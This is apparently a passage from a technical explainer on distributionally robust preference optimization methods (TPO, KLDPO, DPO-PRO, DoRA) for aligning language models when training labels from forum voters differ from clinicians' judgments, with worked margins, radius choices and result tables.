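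A small target sample can at least show how large the shift is. For the advice service, the change in the share of health questions alone gives a total variation distance of at least 0.70. But a radius of 0.70 over complete pairs lies between two values at which the reward models scored 16 to 18 points below the ordinary reward model. Using 0.70 as a limit on group proportions would be much safer, because only the balance between health and other questions could then change.

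Relabelled pairs can set TPO's label radius in the same way. If clinicians reverse 36 of 200 forum labels on health questions, the estimated reversal rate is 18%, with an interval of about 13% to 24%. The best margin is then 1.5, with a range of about 1.2 to 1.9. The rate doesn't need to be corrected for ordinary disagreement among clinicians, because at a margin of 1.5 the model's confidence matches the chance that a random clinician agrees with the label. TPO allows a different radius for each group, so topics on which clinicians rarely disagree with forum voters could have a much smaller radius.

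The developer could also train with several radii and compare the models on the target pairs. With 400 pairs, the comparison would clearly show a loss as large as the reward model's 11 points at a radius of 0.4, but it would not detect the 0.6-point gain at a radius of 0.2.

The experiments with these methods give little evidence of how well any of this would work. Mandal and colleagues compared radii on the target tests, so their best scores are somewhat too high. The public health experiment with DPO-PRO used a single fixed radius. A proper test would set the radius from a few hundred target pairs, measure performance on other target pairs, and compare the result with simply training on the first set.

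### Knowing the size of a shift but not its direction

Even a perfectly chosen radius gives the model no information about what the target's judges prefer. On the health question where 70% of voters but only 20% of clinicians prefer the bold answer, the formulas above give these optimal margins:

| Training on forum labels | Margin for the bold answer | Loss on clinicians' labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.85 | 1.03 |
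| TPO's label penalty, radius 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| KLDPO, temperature 1 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Any of the three at its most robust | 0 | 0.69 |
| Exact importance weights that depend on the label | −1.39 | 0.50 |

The robust methods reduce the harm from the voters' preferences, but at best they leave the model indifferent. They can't make it favour caution, because the forum data give no reason to expect a shift towards caution rather than towards even more boldness. Exact importance weights can reverse the preference, but only with information from clinicians. A developer with a representative target sample therefore has good reason to try targeted weights, such as those IW-DPO estimates, before a worst-case method.

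### Adding classifier scores to a robust loss

*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* combines the two approaches in a method called DoRA. Classifiers first estimate how closely each training example resembles the target distribution. The resulting score $a_i$ then multiplies the example's loss inside the KL-robust objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\,a_i \ell_i/\lambda}\Big),$$

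where $\lambda$ is the temperature. An example with a high loss gets a large weight only if it also has a high score. Suppose a mislabelled pair has a loss of 2.13 and a hard but correct pair has a loss of 1. At $\lambda = 1$, without scores, the mislabelled pair has about three times as much influence on the update. If its score is 0.3 and the correct pair's is 1.2, the correct pair has about seven times as much.

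The DoRA experiments included versions with only one of the two ingredients. They used four responses per prompt, with a version of DPO for ranked lists and another ranking method called LIRE. These are the win rates against the datasets' preferred responses for Mistral-7B, in per cent:

| Method and task | Ordinary loss | Robust loss only | Scores only | Both (DoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, dialogue | 75.0 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
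| DPO, summaries | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| LIRE, dialogue | 72.8 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| LIRE, summaries | 82.5 | 70.0 | 78.3 | 81.0 |

For LIRE, the robust loss alone lowered results by 8 to 12 points. Adding the scores reversed nearly all of that drop on summaries and more than reversed it on dialogue. For DPO, the differences were small. On UltraFeedback, the DPO model did slightly worse with DoRA. The paper suggests this is because the preferred responses there came from several models, which makes it harder for a classifier to learn what the target looks like. Forum answers written by thousands of members could cause the same difficulty.

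These classifiers learned to distinguish the preferred responses in the training data from the others, without a separate target sample, so the "target" was whatever the source's judges had chosen. For the advice service, the developer could instead train a classifier on the clinicians' 400 preferred and 400 rejected answers. Training it to distinguish service answers from forum answers would be a mistake, because it could succeed by recognising the writing style of the developer's model. The developer should also score only the winning answer in each forum pair, because averaging a single classifier's scores for both answers would give the same result whichever had won.

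### Starting from a flawed target sample

An unrepresentative target sample can still be a better centre for the ambiguity set than the source data. In the earlier example of early users, health questions rose from 60% of prompts at launch to 80% later. A set centred on the forum's 10% needs a radius of 0.7 to include the later mix, and so includes every health share from 0% to 80%. A set centred on the launch sample needs a radius of only 0.2, and its range is 40% to 80%.

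The narrower range matters because robust training shifts weight towards whichever group currently has the higher loss. If the model becomes better at health questions than at others, the worst case in the forum-centred set contains no health questions, so training would neglect the service's main topic. In the launch-centred set, at least 40% of the weight stays on health. TPO centres its set on the training proportions, but replacing those with the launch proportions would be a small change.

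The same approach could work with labels from a single hospital. The developer would train on those clinicians' labels and set the label radius to the rate at which clinicians elsewhere reverse them. If a second hospital relabelled 100 pairs and reversed 10, the radius would be 0.1 and the best margin 2.2. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 6% to 17%, and the rate at a third hospital could differ, so a radius near the upper end would be more cautious.
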